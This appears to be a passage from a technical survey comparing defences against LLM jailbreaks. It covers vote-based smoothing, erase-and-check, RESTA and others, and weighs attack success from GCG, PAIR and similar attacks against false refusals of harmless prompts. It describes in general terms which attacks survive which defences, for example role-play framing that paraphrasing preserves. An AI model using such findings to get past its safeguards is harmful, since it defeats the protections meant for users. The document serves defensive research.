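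A second problem arises with attacks. The formula gives the response to an accepted prompt as LLM(G), where G is the harmful request alone. But the wrapper receives P, which for a GCG attack is G plus a suffix, and a defender who could separate the two would not need a vote. A harmless prompt has no suffix, so G and P are the same and the formula makes sense.

The experiments can't have used LLM(G), the model's response to the bare request, to score attacks. Aligned models refuse most bare requests, so every attack would have had a success rate close to zero, but AutoDAN-Turbo succeeded 51% of the time against the random version on Vicuna. Either the wrapper answered the full prompt P, or the experimenters counted a success whenever the vote accepted. The second is more likely, because Lin and colleagues define a successful defence as a vote to refuse. The paper doesn't link to any code that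 would settle the question.

This conflict matters less than the similar one in the tilted rule, because counting accepted votes can only overstate an attack's success on a wrapper that answers the original prompt P. We can therefore use the attack results as upper limits on that success. The accuracy results are little help in estimating how many harmless prompts the vote would refuse.

No experiment tests the response rule on its own or deliberately varies the vote threshold. Removing the rewriting step raised GCG's success rate from 0% to 7.2% on Vicuna and from 1.0% to 10.3% on Qwen2.5, but Lin and colleagues report no accuracy scores for that comparison.

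A running-time test changed the voting threshold by accident. With N = 2, "more than half" means both copies, so a single refusal rejects the prompt. GCG's success rate on Llama-2 was between 0.5% and 1.0% with two copies and between 0% and 0.8% with ten, depending on the type of noise. Using two copies instead of ten cut the time per prompt from 7.7 seconds to 1.6. Two copies under this stricter rule may be a faster substitute for ten under a majority vote, at least against an attack as fragile as GCG. The false refusal rate at N = 2 is unknown.

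### Erase-and-check and its one-hit rule

Erase-and-check has the strictest possible threshold, because the wrapper rejects a prompt if a safety filter flags any version of it. The filter checks the full prompt and shortened versions made by deleting one token from the end, then two, and so on up to a limit d. These deletions aren't random, and the protected model doesn't have to answer the shortened prompts because the filter classifies them directly.

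This strict rule lets Kumar, Agarwal and colleagues (2023) prove a simple guarantee in *Certifying LLM Safety against Adversarial Prompting*. If an attacker adds a suffix of at most d tokens to a harmful request, one of the shortened versions is exactly the original request. If the filter recognises that request as harmful, the wrapper must reject the attack, whatever the suffix contains. The detection rate on attacked prompts is therefore at least the filter's detection rate on plain ones. Llama 2 detected 92% of 520 plain requests, and DistilBERT, a small classifier the researchers trained for the task, detected all 120 test requests.

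Unlike the k-unstable argument for SmoothLLM, the guarantee doesn't assume that suffixes are fragile, but it does depend on the threshold. Kumar and colleagues show that a majority vote over the same shortened versions can't certify suffixes longer than d/2. With d = 20, that is ten tokens at best, and usually fewer, because the filter may not flag a harmful request once its last few words are missing. They didn't report how many fewer safe prompts would be wrongly flagged under a majority vote.

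A randomised variant checks only a sample of the shortened versions, so it loses the guarantee. With d = 20 and a 30% sample, it caught more than 90% of GCG attacks built to fool the DistilBERT filter, including those with 20-token suffixes. A 30% sample contains the exact original request only 30% of the time, so the filter must have caught most of the long attacks from versions that still carried part of the suffix. Sampling can't cause more false alarms than checking the full set, so it is another way to loosen the rule.

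### How false alarms grow with the number of versions

Under a one-hit rule, each extra version gives the filter another chance to flag a safe prompt by mistake. In the suffix mode, Kumar and colleagues found that, for every limit up to 30 tokens, the wrapper correctly labelled at least 97% of 520 safe prompts with the Llama 2 filter and 98% of 120 with DistilBERT.

The test prompts partly explain those figures. ChatGPT wrote them, and they are mostly encyclopaedic requests, such as describing the life of Marie Curie. They average about 15 tokens, so a limit of 20 already erases the typical prompt completely, and raising the limit has no further effect on it. The instructions for the Llama 2 filter also told it to answer "not harmful" when a request was unclear or too short, which helps fragments pass the filter.

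The number of versions rises quickly when the attacker can put text anywhere in the prompt. For a 15-token prompt, deleting every block of up to 12 tokens gives 114 shortened versions, or 115 versions counting the original. If the filter wrongly flagged 0.2% of versions independently, the wrapper would reject 3% of safe prompts with 15 versions and about 21% with 115. With the Llama 2 filter, Kumar and colleagues found that accuracy fell faster in this mode, and they stopped at 12 tokens because accuracy deteriorated significantly beyond that length.

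DistilBERT, by contrast, labelled 98.3% of safe prompts correctly when the wrapper deleted blocks of up to 30 tokens. When the wrapper deleted any combination of up to six tokens, which produces several thousand versions of a typical prompt, it labelled 99.2% correctly, making one mistake in 120 prompts. The researchers had trained this filter on shortened versions of safe prompts, so it had learned to recognise harmless text with missing tokens. The number of versions matters much less for a judge trained this way than for a keyword judge, which has no such training.

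Other researchers have found far more false alarms. In tests by Lin and colleagues, erase-and-check cut Vicuna's instruction-following accuracy from 38.1% to 19.3%. It passes accepted prompts on unchanged, so it must have rejected about half of the instructions Vicuna could follow. The same calculation gives rejection rates of 53% for Llama-2, 44% for Qwen2.5 and 25% for GPT-3.5. A single fixed filter would reject the same instructions whichever model it protected, so these differences suggest that each model acted as its own filter.

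In *Gradient Cuff*, Hu, Chen and Ho (2024) tested erase-and-check with Llama-2 and Vicuna checking their own prompts. They concluded that it rejects too many harmless questions from Chatbot Arena, a website where the public compares chatbots, to be practical. Reaching the 97% and 98% figures thus seems to require either a specially trained filter or very simple prompts.

The evidence on semantic attacks is mixed. These attacks have no suffix to erase, so the guarantee doesn't apply, but the filter may still detect the harmful request. Erase-and-check cut PAIR's success from 98% to 6% in the tests on Vicuna. *Breaking the Assumptions* found almost no effect with 100 fluent jailbreaks on six newer open-weight models. The average success rate was 13.33% without the defence and 13.16% with it, and the rate with the defence was the same whether the wrapper erased up to 10%, 30% or 50% of the prompt.

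However, that audit can't have used the published rule. It counts 91 successful jailbreaks among 283 cases in which every shortened version was judged unsafe, and the wrapper would have rejected all 283 under the one-hit rule. Success also rose from 0% to 11% on DeepSeek-r1, though a wrapper that only rejects prompts shouldn't make a model less safe. The flat result across erasure lengths is still to be expected when a harmful meaning runs through the whole prompt.

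### Choosing the false refusal rate first

A defender can also set the threshold according to how many false refusals users will tolerate, as Hu and colleagues do in Gradient Cuff. This defence first samples several responses to the unaltered prompt and rejects the prompt if more than half are refusals, which is a majority vote with no noise except the model's own randomness. It then adds small random shifts to the prompt's internal numerical representation and measures how sharply the refusal rate changes. The rate tends to change sharply for attacks, so the defence rejects any prompt for which this sharpness exceeds the threshold.

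Before deploying Gradient Cuff, the defender runs its test on a collection of harmless queries and sets the threshold so that the total refusal rate stays below a chosen limit, such as 5%. On Vicuna, Gradient Cuff reduced the average success rate of six attacks from 76.7% to 25.7%. The same calibration would work for RA-LLM's t or the margin of a tilted vote. The limit on refusals holds only for prompts like those in the collection, as erase-and-check's results on different kinds of safe prompts show.

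### Which results can be compared

The table summarises the main results. False refusals are the share of harmless prompts rejected, except in the rows marked with an asterisk, which show the share of instruction-following accuracy lost.

| Defence and test | Prompt rejected when | False refusals | Attack success |
|---|---|---|---|
| RA-LLM on Vicuna, t = 0.2 | Over 20% of copies draw refusals | 1.3% | GCG 10.7% |
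| RA-LLM on Vicuna, t = 0.35 | Over 35% of copies draw refusals | 0.7% | GCG 15.3% |
| DR-Smoothing (trained) on Vicuna | At least half of copies draw refusals | 4%* | GCG 0%, PAIR 20% |
| Erase-and-check on Vicuna, tested by Lin and colleagues | Filter flags any version | 49%* | GCG 0%, PAIR 6% |
| Erase-and-check with Llama 2 filter, tested by Kumar and colleagues | Filter flags any version | 3% | At most 8% for suffixes up to d tokens |
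| Erase-and-check with DistilBERT filter, tested by Kumar and colleagues | Filter flags any version | 2% | 0% for suffixes up to d tokens |

Only the two RA-LLM rows isolate the effect of the threshold, because they use the same model, attacks and questions. Undefended Vicuna already refused 0.7% of those questions, so the looser setting added no refusals. The DR-Smoothing row and the erase-and-check row below it also share a model, attacks and harmless prompts, but the defences differ in much more than their thresholds. DR-Smoothing's 4% is probably due more to rewritten prompts than to refusals.

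The last two rows compare two filters under the same rule, on overlapping sets of prompts. Their attack figures are guaranteed limits on how many harmful prompts get past the filter, and a prompt that gets past still has to jailbreak the model. Comparing these figures with the measured success rates in the other rows would therefore be misleading. Ranking RA-LLM against DR-Smoothing on GCG would also be misleading, because the researchers built their attacks separately and used different harmless prompts.

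## Experiments with noise that preserves meaning

A wrapper can use heavy noise if it answers the original prompt. A wrapper that returns a response to a noisy copy of the prompt, as SmoothLLM does, needs gentler noise to be more accurate, because changing the vote threshold cannot fix an answer that the noise has made worse. But a semantic attack works through its meaning, so noise that preserves the meaning of every prompt may also preserve the attack.

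### SemanticSmooth's rewriting and its policy

SemanticSmooth, which Ji and colleagues released as a preprint in 2024 and published in December 2025, keeps SmoothLLM's vote but rewrites the prompt instead of scrambling its characters. The protected model rewrites the prompt using one of seven operations. It can correct the spelling and grammar, put the verbs in the past tense, replace nouns and verbs with synonyms, translate the prompt into French, summarise it, paraphrase it or format it as a Markdown document. DR-Smoothing's repair step uses operations from this list.

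The model then answers ten rewritten copies, and GPT-3.5 labels the responses for the vote. The user still gets an answer to an altered prompt, but that prompt is usually easy to read.

The operations differ greatly in strength. Correcting the spelling of a well-written question hardly changes it, whereas a summary can leave out whole sentences. Ji and colleagues therefore trained a small network, called a policy, that reads each prompt and assigns a probability to each operation. The training maximises

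E[−JUDGE(F(T(x′)))] + E[CORRECT(F(T(x)))],

where x′ is an attack prompt, x is a harmless prompt, T is the operation drawn from the policy and F is the model. JUDGE is 1 if the model complies and −1 if it refuses. CORRECT is 1 for a right answer and −1 for a wrong one.

If the model refuses a fraction a of the rewritten attacks and correctly answers a fraction c of the rewritten harmless prompts, this sum equals 2(a + c) − 2. Refusing one percentage point more of the attacks therefore raises the sum as much as gaining one point of accuracy on harmless prompts, however rare attacks are in practice. The reward depends on a single rewritten copy rather than on the vote, so training takes less compute.

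The training set had 50 prompts each from GCG, PAIR and the instruction-following test. Ji and colleagues state that these differ from the evaluation prompts, but they also report testing on all 541 instructions in the instruction-following test. Some of the test instructions may therefore have appeared in training. The other accuracy tests don't have this problem.

### How SemanticSmooth performed

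The published experiments used 150 harmful requests, three times as many as the preprint. AlpacaEval is a win rate, the share of 200 prompts on which GPT-4 preferred the model's response to one from an older OpenAI model. SmoothLLM used ten copies and swap noise at q = 10%. All figures are percentages:

| Model and defence | GCG success | PAIR success | Instruction following | AlpacaEval | PIQA |
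|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vicuna, none | 97.3 | 93.7 | 46.8 | 86.9 | 68.4 |
| Vicuna, SmoothLLM | 2.7 | 50.0 | 18.7 | 58.7 | 25.6 |
| Vicuna, SemanticSmooth | 4.0 | 22.0 | 44.2 | 84.4 | 67.4 |
| GPT-3.5, none | 53.3 | 76.0 | 64.3 | 94.8 | 81.2 |
| GPT-3.5, SmoothLLM | 1.3 | 33.7 | 34.8 | 74.3 | 54.5 |
| GPT-3.5, SemanticSmooth | 4.0 | 6.7 | 59.4 | 87.3 | 78.5 |
| Llama-2, none | 91.3 | 83.3 | 44.7 | 90.4 | 54.2 |
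| Llama-2, SmoothLLM | 1.3 | 36.7 | 14.3 | 67.9 | 20.4 |
| Llama-2, SemanticSmooth | 1.3 | 27.3 | 31.1 | 81.9 | 50.4 |

On Vicuna, SemanticSmooth lost less than three points on each accuracy test, while SmoothLLM lost 28 points on instruction following. SemanticSmooth also stopped far more PAIR attacks than SmoothLLM. With SemanticSmooth, Llama-2 lost nearly a third of its instruction-following accuracy, which Ji and colleagues attribute to its weaker understanding of the rewriting instructions. Since the protected model does its own rewriting, a more capable model may well lose less accuracy.

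Guessing on PIQA should score about 50%, but Vicuna scored 25.6% under SmoothLLM, so many of its responses must have contained no answer that the scoring could recognise. The PIQA scores therefore partly measure whether the model still answers in the expected form, and they aren't comparable with the much higher scores that Robey and colleagues reported for SmoothLLM at q = 5%.

For GPT-3.5, the published version shows better protection than the 2024 preprint but a larger drop in the AlpacaEval score. In the preprint, PAIR's success rate fell from 92% to 28%, and the AlpacaEval score dropped by 2.4 points. In the published version, PAIR's success rate fell from 76.0% to 6.7%, and the AlpacaEval score dropped by 7.5 points.

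The attacks in the table were built against the undefended models. When PAIR refined its prompts against the defended Vicuna instead, it succeeded 36.0% of the time.

### What the policy contributes

Using the same operation for every prompt brings the trade-off back, as these results for Vicuna show:

| Rewriting | PAIR success | Instruction following |
|---|---|---|
| Always correct the spelling | 56.7% | 42.9% |
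| Always summarise | 26.7% | 29.1% |
| Choose at random | 46.7% | 30.7% |
| Choose with the trained policy | 22.0% | 44.2% |

Spelling correction preserves accuracy but does little against PAIR. Summarising stops most PAIR attacks, but its instruction-following score is no better than the 29.2% for SmoothLLM with patch noise. The trained policy does better than any operation used alone on both measures.

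The policy can do this because it alters attacks and harmless prompts differently. Ji and colleagues found that it favoured summaries and Markdown for attacks, and spelling correction and changes of tense for harmless prompts. In effect, it detects attacks and adjusts how heavily it alters each prompt. It also worked on attacks it had not been trained on. The success rate of PromptRS, which finds jailbreaks by random search, fell from 94.7% to 28.7% on Vicuna.

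This also suggests that accuracy might fall on harmless requests that resemble attacks. A novelist asking for a scene told by a poisoner might write something that looks like a PAIR prompt, and the policy could then summarise it and lose half the brief. The accuracy tests consist of ordinary instructions and quiz questions, so they provide little evidence about such requests.

### What a summary can leave out

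One of the instruction-following prompts asks for a poem about missing classes. It must have four sections marked "SECTION X" and end with an exact question about getting money back. Ji and colleagues show what each alteration did to the two formatting conditions:

| Alteration | Section labels | Exact closing question |
|---|---|---|
| Spelling correction | Kept | Kept |
| Synonyms | Kept | Reworded |
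| Summary | Lost | Kept |
| Markdown layout | Lost | Kept |
| SmoothLLM's swap noise | Garbled | Garbled |

The summary kept the request for four sections but left out the labels, so Vicuna wrote a poem without them and failed that condition. Under swap noise, the label became `SEC$ION X`, and Vicuna copied the altered word, heading its sections `SEC$ION`.

The same loss of detail makes summaries effective against attacks. In another example, a PAIR prompt casts the model as a detective and asks how someone could have poisoned a businessman without leaving signs of foul play. The paraphrase kept the detective role, and Vicuna complied. The summary dropped the role but kept the poisoning question, and Vicuna refused. A perfectly faithful summary would have kept both the detective role and the section labels.

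*Breaking the Assumptions* argues more generally that if an attack works through its meaning, a rewrite that preserves the meaning also preserves the attack. In its audit of newer models, semantic smoothing did not reduce the average success rate of fluent jailbreaks. It worked better against PAIR on Vicuna because many of those attacks relied on a framing that a summary could remove.

GCG suffixes, by contrast, depend on exact characters. Ji and colleagues examined 100 GCG prompts that Vicuna had paraphrased. In 83 of them, Vicuna had turned the gibberish into a readable request, such as writing in a humorous tone or as computer code, and in the other 17 it had removed the gibberish. Yet in the attack tests, paraphrasing alone cut GCG's success on Vicuna to 15.3%, so restating what a suffix seems to mean is usually not enough to make it work.

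### RESTA's noise inside the model

A language model converts each token into an embedding, a list of thousands of numbers, before processing it. Hase, Rashid and colleagues (2025), in *Smoothed Embeddings for Robust Language Models*, add their noise to these numbers instead of the text. Their defence, RESTA, works as follows:

1. The program makes ten copies of the prompt's embeddings and adds separate random noise to the user's part of each copy.
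2. The model proposes a next token for every copy. The most common proposal becomes the next token of the response, and the program appends it to all the copies.
3. After 20 tokens, the program drops the noisy copies. The model finishes the response from the undamaged prompt and the 20 tokens already chosen.

The defence does not need a judge. A response that opens with an apology tends to continue as a refusal, even once the model receives the intact attack.

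RESTA preserves more of the prompt partly because its noise, unlike character noise, can be slight. It can shift a token's numbers a little and leave the token recognisable. Hase and colleagues tried four types. The one they call hard directional noise changes an embedding e to

e + z × e/‖e‖,

where ‖e‖ is the length of e and z is a random number with standard deviation σ. This stretches or shrinks the embedding without turning it, on the theory that its direction may carry much of the meaning. A negative z larger than ‖e‖ would reverse the direction, so even this noise is not harmless at high σ.

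Voting also helps because RESTA's copies vote on the words of the answer, much as in image smoothing. If noise makes the model read 350 as 850 in one copy of the temperature question, the other nine copies can outvote it. Long responses benefit further from the switch to the undamaged prompt, but short ones may not, since an answer like "About 177 °C" is complete before the 20th token.

### How RESTA performed

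Hase and colleagues tested RESTA on Vicuna with attack prompts from JailbreakBench. IFEval is the same 541-prompt instruction-following test that Ji and colleagues used. The RESTA rows use hard directional noise, and dashes mark combinations that appear only in charts, without exact values. All figures are percentages:

| Defence | GCG success | PAIR success | AlpacaEval | IFEval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
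| None | 94 | 84.1 | 61.5 | 47.0 |
| SmoothLLM | 7 | 65.8 | 27.8 | 24.0 |
| RESTA, σ = 0.4 | – | 50.0 | 60.5 | 44.4 |
| RESTA, σ = 0.8 | 9 | – | 57.7 | 31.4 |
| RESTA, σ = 1.0 | 2 | 30.4 | 50.3 | 27.5 |

At σ = 0.4, Vicuna kept nearly all of its accuracy, but half of the PAIR prompts still worked. At σ = 1.0, RESTA stopped more of both attacks than SmoothLLM did, but its IFEval score was only 3.5 points higher than SmoothLLM's. A defender has to choose one setting before knowing which attack will come, and σ = 1.0 is the only setting with exact figures for both attacks.

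At σ = 0.8, Vicuna kept 94% of its score on one accuracy test, AlpacaEval, but only 67% on the other, IFEval. AlpacaEval's judge compares two responses and may prefer a fluent one that misses a word limit, while IFEval's program marks that response as a failure. The two research teams' AlpacaEval scores aren't comparable, because Hase and colleagues had the judge compare each response with one from a version of Vicuna.

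To check whether the embedding noise mattered, Hase and colleagues replaced it with character noise and kept the token voting and the 20-token limit. With patch noise at 8%, the IFEval score was 31.4%, the same as RESTA's at σ = 0.8. GCG succeeded 44% of the time with character noise and 9% with embedding noise. RESTA's advantage over SmoothLLM is therefore not due to the voting alone.

Results for a random-search attack depended heavily on the model. On Vicuna, RESTA with a softer kind of directional noise cut the attack's success rate from 96% to 44%, with an IFEval score of 34.8%. On Llama-2, a small amount of noise cut the success rate from 69% to zero, and the IFEval score fell only from 38.3% to 36.8%. Character noise at 2% also stopped all of these attacks on Llama-2, with an IFEval score of 34.2%, which suggests that the type of noise makes little difference when an attack is this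 fragile.

### Training the model to read prompts with gaps

SemanticSmooth and RESTA leave the protected model unchanged. Certified Semantic Smoothing, the method in *Provable Defense Framework for LLM Jailbreaks via Noise-Augumented Alignment*, retrains it to handle the noise, as developers do with image classifiers. For each copy of the prompt, the wrapper keeps the system prompt and chat formatting, picks k of the user's N tokens at random, and hides the rest by blocking the model's attention to them, so the visible tokens keep their original positions. A majority vote then labels the prompt safe or harmful.

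An ordinary model handles such gaps badly, so the researchers fine-tuned Llama-3-8B to give the correct safety label for safety prompts with a varying share of the tokens hidden. They call this noise-augmented alignment tuning. They report no results for the defence without this tuning, so its contribution is unknown.

A larger k lets the model see more of each question, which raises accuracy. It also makes the attacker's tokens visible in more copies, which shrinks the certified radius, the number of altered tokens that provably can't change the vote. If the attacker alters r tokens, the share of copies in which all of them are hidden is

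ρ = C(N − r, k) / C(N, k).

Those copies are the same with or without the attack. In the worst case, the attacker controls the vote of every other copy. The reported results on MMLU, the set of exam questions, show the trade-off:

| Share of tokens kept | MMLU accuracy | Reported median radius |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 34.2% | 28 tokens |
| 30% | 56.1% | 21 tokens |
| 50% | 65.8% | 15 tokens |
| 70% | 67.9% | 8 tokens |
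| 90% | 68.3% | 1 token |

The researchers recommend keeping 70%. At that setting, they report that GCG's success rate fell from 84.2% to 1.2%, TAP's from 68.9% to 0.8% and AutoDAN's from 72.1% to 1.5%.

### Problems with the certificate and the accuracy figures

The direction of the trade-off is right, but the radii are wrong. Let pA be the share of copies that vote for the winning label and pB the share that vote for the other. The printed theorem requires pA − pB > 1 − 2ρ, but its proof gives the stricter condition pA − pB > 2(1 − ρ).

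The proof's version is the correct one. Suppose an attacker alters one token and the wrapper keeps 70% of the tokens. The altered token then appears in 70% of the copies, and if its presence is enough to change the model's label, the attacker wins the vote. The method therefore can't certify even one altered token when it keeps half of the tokens or more. It can certify at most one when it keeps 30%, and at most six when it keeps 10%.

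The reported radii don't follow from the printed condition either. The certificates used 100,000 copies and a confidence level of 99.9%. Even if the classifier gave all 100,000 copies the same label, the printed condition would certify at most seven altered tokens at 70% retention. The reported median is eight, and a separate table gives a mean of 14.6.

The accuracy figures are also inconsistent. The paper defines benign accuracy as the MMLU score, but gives it as 94.1% in the main comparison and 67.9% in the table of retention rates. The main comparison lists 96.5% for the undefended model, so the 94.1% may be the share of harmless prompts that the vote accepts. Neither table gives an MMLU score for the undefended model.

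It is also unclear whether the model answered the original exam questions or the copies with gaps. The published algorithm outputs only a safety label and a radius, and has no step for generating a response. Hiding 30% of every question instead of 10% lowered accuracy by just 0.4 points, which would be surprising if the model had answered from the copies with gaps. It would make more sense if the model answered the original question after a "safe" vote. In that case, the scores would be little evidence of how well training repairs the damage.

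The low attack success rates don't depend on the certificate, so they may still be correct. But they would be experimental results, like those for SmoothLLM, not guarantees.

### What the methods cost

| Defence | Work per prompt | Training | Access needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| SmoothLLM | 10 responses | None | Text only |
| SemanticSmooth | 10 rewrites, 10 responses and 10 judgements | A small policy network | Text only |
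| RESTA | 10 copies for the first 20 tokens, then one | None | Embeddings and token selection |
| Certified Semantic Smoothing | Many gapped copies, 100,000 for a certificate | Fine-tuning of the model | Weights and attention |

SemanticSmooth is the slowest in normal use. In tests on Vicuna with one graphics processor, Ji and colleagues measured 0.7 seconds per prompt without a defence, 7.8 with SmoothLLM and 51.4 with SemanticSmooth. With four processors in parallel, the times were 0.2, 0.6 and 3.4 seconds. But SemanticSmooth is the only one of the three gentler methods that a customer could add to a closed model such as GPT-3.5.

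RESTA adds much less computation than SmoothLLM. For a 300-token response, the model generates 200 tokens across the ten copies and then 280 more, for a total of 480, while SmoothLLM would generate about 3,000. But only someone who runs the model, either its developer or a user of an open-weight model, can change its embeddings.

Certified Semantic Smoothing reportedly takes 1.95 seconds per prompt, compared with 0.85 for the undefended model. The attack tests must therefore have used far fewer than 100,000 copies, but the number isn't given. The certification runs took about 450 hours of processor time in total on high-end hardware.

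### How close they come to undefended accuracy

None of the three methods fully reaches undefended accuracy. The table shows how much of the undefended score SemanticSmooth and RESTA kept, and the attack success that remained:

| Defence and model | Instruction following kept | AlpacaEval kept | GCG success | PAIR success |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SemanticSmooth, Vicuna | 94% | 97% | 4.0% | 22.0% |
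| SemanticSmooth, GPT-3.5 | 92% | 92% | 4.0% | 6.7% |
| SemanticSmooth, Llama-2 | 70% | 91% | 1.3% | 27.3% |
| RESTA, Vicuna, σ = 0.4 | 94% | 98% | – | 50.0% |
| RESTA, Vicuna, σ = 1.0 | 59% | 82% | 2% | 30.4% |

Certified Semantic Smoothing looks better still, with 94.1% accuracy, compared with 96.5% without the defence, and a GCG success rate of 1.2%. However, the conflicting figures make that result hard to rely on.

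The two Vicuna rows in which the model kept 94% of its instruction following can be compared fairly directly, because both teams used the same version of the model and the same test. The undefended scores were almost identical, at 46.8% and 47%. SemanticSmooth let through about a quarter of the PAIR attacks that had worked on the undefended model, and RESTA let through about three-fifths. The teams used different attack prompts and judges, but that is unlikely to explain the whole gap. SemanticSmooth's advantage probably comes from its policy, which can alter a suspicious prompt more heavily than an ordinary one, whereas RESTA applies the same level of noise to both.

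SemanticSmooth's remaining loss might shrink if the wrapper used the rewritten copies only for the vote and then answered the original prompt. The improvement would be largest for Llama-2, since its rewrites did the most damage. This approach would require a judge that can distinguish refusals from harmless answers, and none of these experiments tested the combination.

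## Independent comparisons, newer models and informed attackers

One independent comparison seems to have used SmoothLLM's altered copies only for the vote and then answered the original prompt. It found almost no loss of accuracy, while other groups found large losses. Much of the disagreement arises because the groups built different wrappers and called them all SmoothLLM.

### A comparison that found no loss

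Mai, Pan and colleagues (2025), in *You Can't Eat Your Cake and Have It Too*, tested seven defences on seven models. They measured accuracy with 570 multiple-choice questions adapted from MMLU, and an answer counted only if it was right and in the requested format. For false refusals they used 500 prompts that merely sound harmful, such as "how to kill a mosquito". Half of these carry the label "controversial", so some of the refusals may be reasonable. The results for SmoothLLM, in per cent, were:

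| Model | Accuracy, undefended → defended | Refusals, undefended → defended |
|---|---|---|
| Mistral v0.3 | 54 → 54 | 5 → 8 |
| Mistral v0.2 | 18 → 18 | 7 → 10 |
| Vicuna | 48 → 47 | 11 → 29 |
| Llama 2 | 31 → 31 | 46 → 60 |
| Llama 3 | 66 → 65 | 19 → 36 |
| GPT-3.5 | 65 → 65 | 8 → 15 |
| GPT-4 | 77 → 77 | 9 → 12 |

No model lost more than one point of accuracy, even with q at 10%. In the original SmoothLLM experiments, swap noise with q at 5% lowered PIQA scores by 11 to 12 points. Llama 2's score was already too low to fall much further, but GPT-4's was high enough to fall a long way.

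The set-up probably explains this. Mai and colleagues used N = 2 and γ = 1/2, gave the model the original prompt along with the two altered copies, and evaluated the responses together. They don't specify which response they scored, but it was probably the one to the original prompt. SmoothLLM's accuracy figures are within a point of those for the study's perplexity filter, which accepts or rejects prompts without altering them. SmoothLLM therefore seems to have worked as a detector in front of an otherwise normal model.

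With two copies, a margin of 1/2 is also the tilted margin, (N−1)/N, so a single refusal rejects the prompt. The refusal rates fit this rule fairly well. If the model refused each copy independently, and as often as it refused the original prompt, the rule would reject 34% of the prompts for Llama 3 and 15% for GPT-3.5. The measured rates were 36% and 15%. A majority vote over all three responses would have rejected only 9% and 2%. The fit is looser for Llama 2, where the single-refusal rule predicts 71% and the measured rate was 60%.

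This may therefore be an accidental test of the corrected tilted rule. Mai and colleagues report that SmoothLLM cut attack success by an average of 13% across six types of attack. Accuracy on exam questions stayed the same, but refusals of harmless prompts that look suspicious rose from an average of 15% to 24%. On their combined index of accuracy, safety and false refusals, SmoothLLM scored 0.64 and the undefended models 0.63. Using ten copies under the same rule would probably stop more attacks but also refuse more harmless prompts.

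### Two comparisons from 2024

Wang, Bai and colleagues (2024), in *Defending LLMs against Jailbreaking Attacks via Backtranslation*, used SmoothLLM as a rival to their own defence. They set N = 3 and q = 10% with swap noise, and the user received a response to an altered copy. GPT-4 graded the responses to 80 harmless prompts from MT-Bench, a test of open-ended conversation, on a scale from 1 to 10:

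| Model | No defence | SmoothLLM | Paraphrasing | Backtranslation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 8.71 | 7.35 | 8.43 | 8.60 |
| Llama-2 | 7.36 | 5.81 | 7.23 | 7.26 |
| Vicuna | 6.80 | 5.89 | 6.69 | 6.34 |

SmoothLLM lost between 13% and 21% of the undefended score. Paraphrasing, which rewrites the prompt once and takes no vote, lost at most 3%.

Backtranslation also answers the original prompt. A language model reads the response and guesses what request led to it, and the wrapper refuses if the protected model refuses that request. Otherwise the user gets the first response unchanged. The drop on Vicuna must therefore come from false refusals. A filter that ignores implausible guesses helped, since Vicuna scored only 6.11 without it.

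A simpler check, in which the model rates the harmfulness of its own response, kept GPT-3.5's MT-Bench score at 8.58 and stopped 66% of PAIR attacks, compared with 70% for SmoothLLM. Without a defence, 36% of these attacks failed. The check didn't work as well on Llama-2 and Vicuna, which rated most harmless prompts as unethical or illegal.

Xu, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *A Comprehensive Study of Jailbreak Attack versus Defense for Large Language Models*, measured how many of 805 harmless prompts each defence accepted. They also measured how many working attacks got through:

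| Model | Harmless accepted, SmoothLLM | Harmless accepted, RA-LLM | PAIR let through, SmoothLLM | PAIR let through, RA-LLM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2 | 94% | 88% | 77% | 60% |
| Vicuna | 89% | 76% | 71% | 23% |
| GPT-3.5 | 94% | 83% | 79% | 54% |

RA-LLM, which deletes parts of the prompt for its vote and then answers the original, stopped more PAIR attacks but refused more harmless prompts. Acceptance rates don't measure the quality of the answers. When a prompt passes SmoothLLM's vote, the user still gets a response to a damaged copy, so accuracy could fall much more than the acceptance rate, which was 89%.

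Xu and colleagues give no acceptance rate for the undefended models, so some of the refusals may not be due to the defences. They point out that the phrase lists used by both methods misclassify harmless replies such as "I'm sorry, I do not understand".

RA-LLM's 76% on Vicuna needs particular caution. The count behind it, 608 of 805, is identical to the count for an unrelated perplexity defence on the same model. This may be a coincidence or a copying error. The paper that introduced RA-LLM reported far fewer refusals on Vicuna, but it used search queries, which are probably an easier test.

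Xu and colleagues also swap the descriptions of the two methods, attributing random deletion to SmoothLLM and character changes to RA-LLM. They probably still report the results under the right names, because SmoothLLM's weakness against PAIR and RA-LLM's relative strength against semantic attacks both match earlier findings.

### Different systems called SmoothLLM

The versions differ in almost every setting:

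| Source | N | q | Labels in the vote | Response to an accepted prompt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Robey and colleagues, JBB-Behaviors test | 10 | 5% | Llama Guard for PAIR | From an altered copy |
| Wang and colleagues | 3 | 10% | Refusal or not | From an altered copy |
| Mai and colleagues | 2 | 10% | Not specified | Probably from the original prompt |
| Xu and colleagues | Not specified | Not specified | Phrase list | Not specified |
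| PandaGuard's default code | 3 | 10% | Phrase list | From an altered copy |
| *Breaking the Assumptions* | 10 | 10% | Probably Llama Guard 3 | Not specified |

The last column probably explains most of the disagreement about accuracy. Wang and colleagues and Mai and colleagues both tested GPT-3.5 with the same q and nearly the same N, but one group found a 16% drop in quality and the other found none. One test used open-ended questions and the other used multiple choice, but this is unlikely to be the main reason for the disagreement, because the original SmoothLLM experiments also used multiple choice and found clear losses with less noise.

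Other comparisons support this explanation. In the SemanticSmooth, RESTA and DR-Smoothing papers, ordinary SmoothLLM cut Vicuna's instruction-following score by roughly half or more, on a stricter measure than MT-Bench.

The number of copies affects refusals and attacks more than answer quality. With two copies, one refusal is enough for the vote to reject a prompt, while with three it takes two. If the model refuses each copy of a harmless prompt 5% of the time, independently, the vote rejects 9.8% of such prompts with two copies and 0.7% with three. An attack that survives in each copy 30% of the time, also independently, gets through in 9% of cases with two copies, 22% with three and 5% with ten.

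The number of copies could also explain some of the differences in robustness. In the test by Wang and colleagues, GCG's success on Vicuna fell from 92% to 8%, whereas Robey and colleagues reported 1% on JBB-Behaviors. If an attack had an 18% chance of surviving in each copy, about 9% of attacks would get through with three copies but only 0.4% with ten. Real prompts vary, and the two groups used different attacks, so the number of copies may not be the whole explanation. But a result with three copies shouldn't be used to judge the version with ten.

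### PandaGuard and the choice of judge

*PandaGuard* (Shen, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) is the largest comparison and covers 49 models and 19 types of attack, using the harmful requests in JBB-Behaviors. An attack counted as successful only if a language model gave the response the maximum harmfulness score of 10. On average across the models, every defence lowered attack success, and paraphrasing and semantic smoothing were among the most effective.

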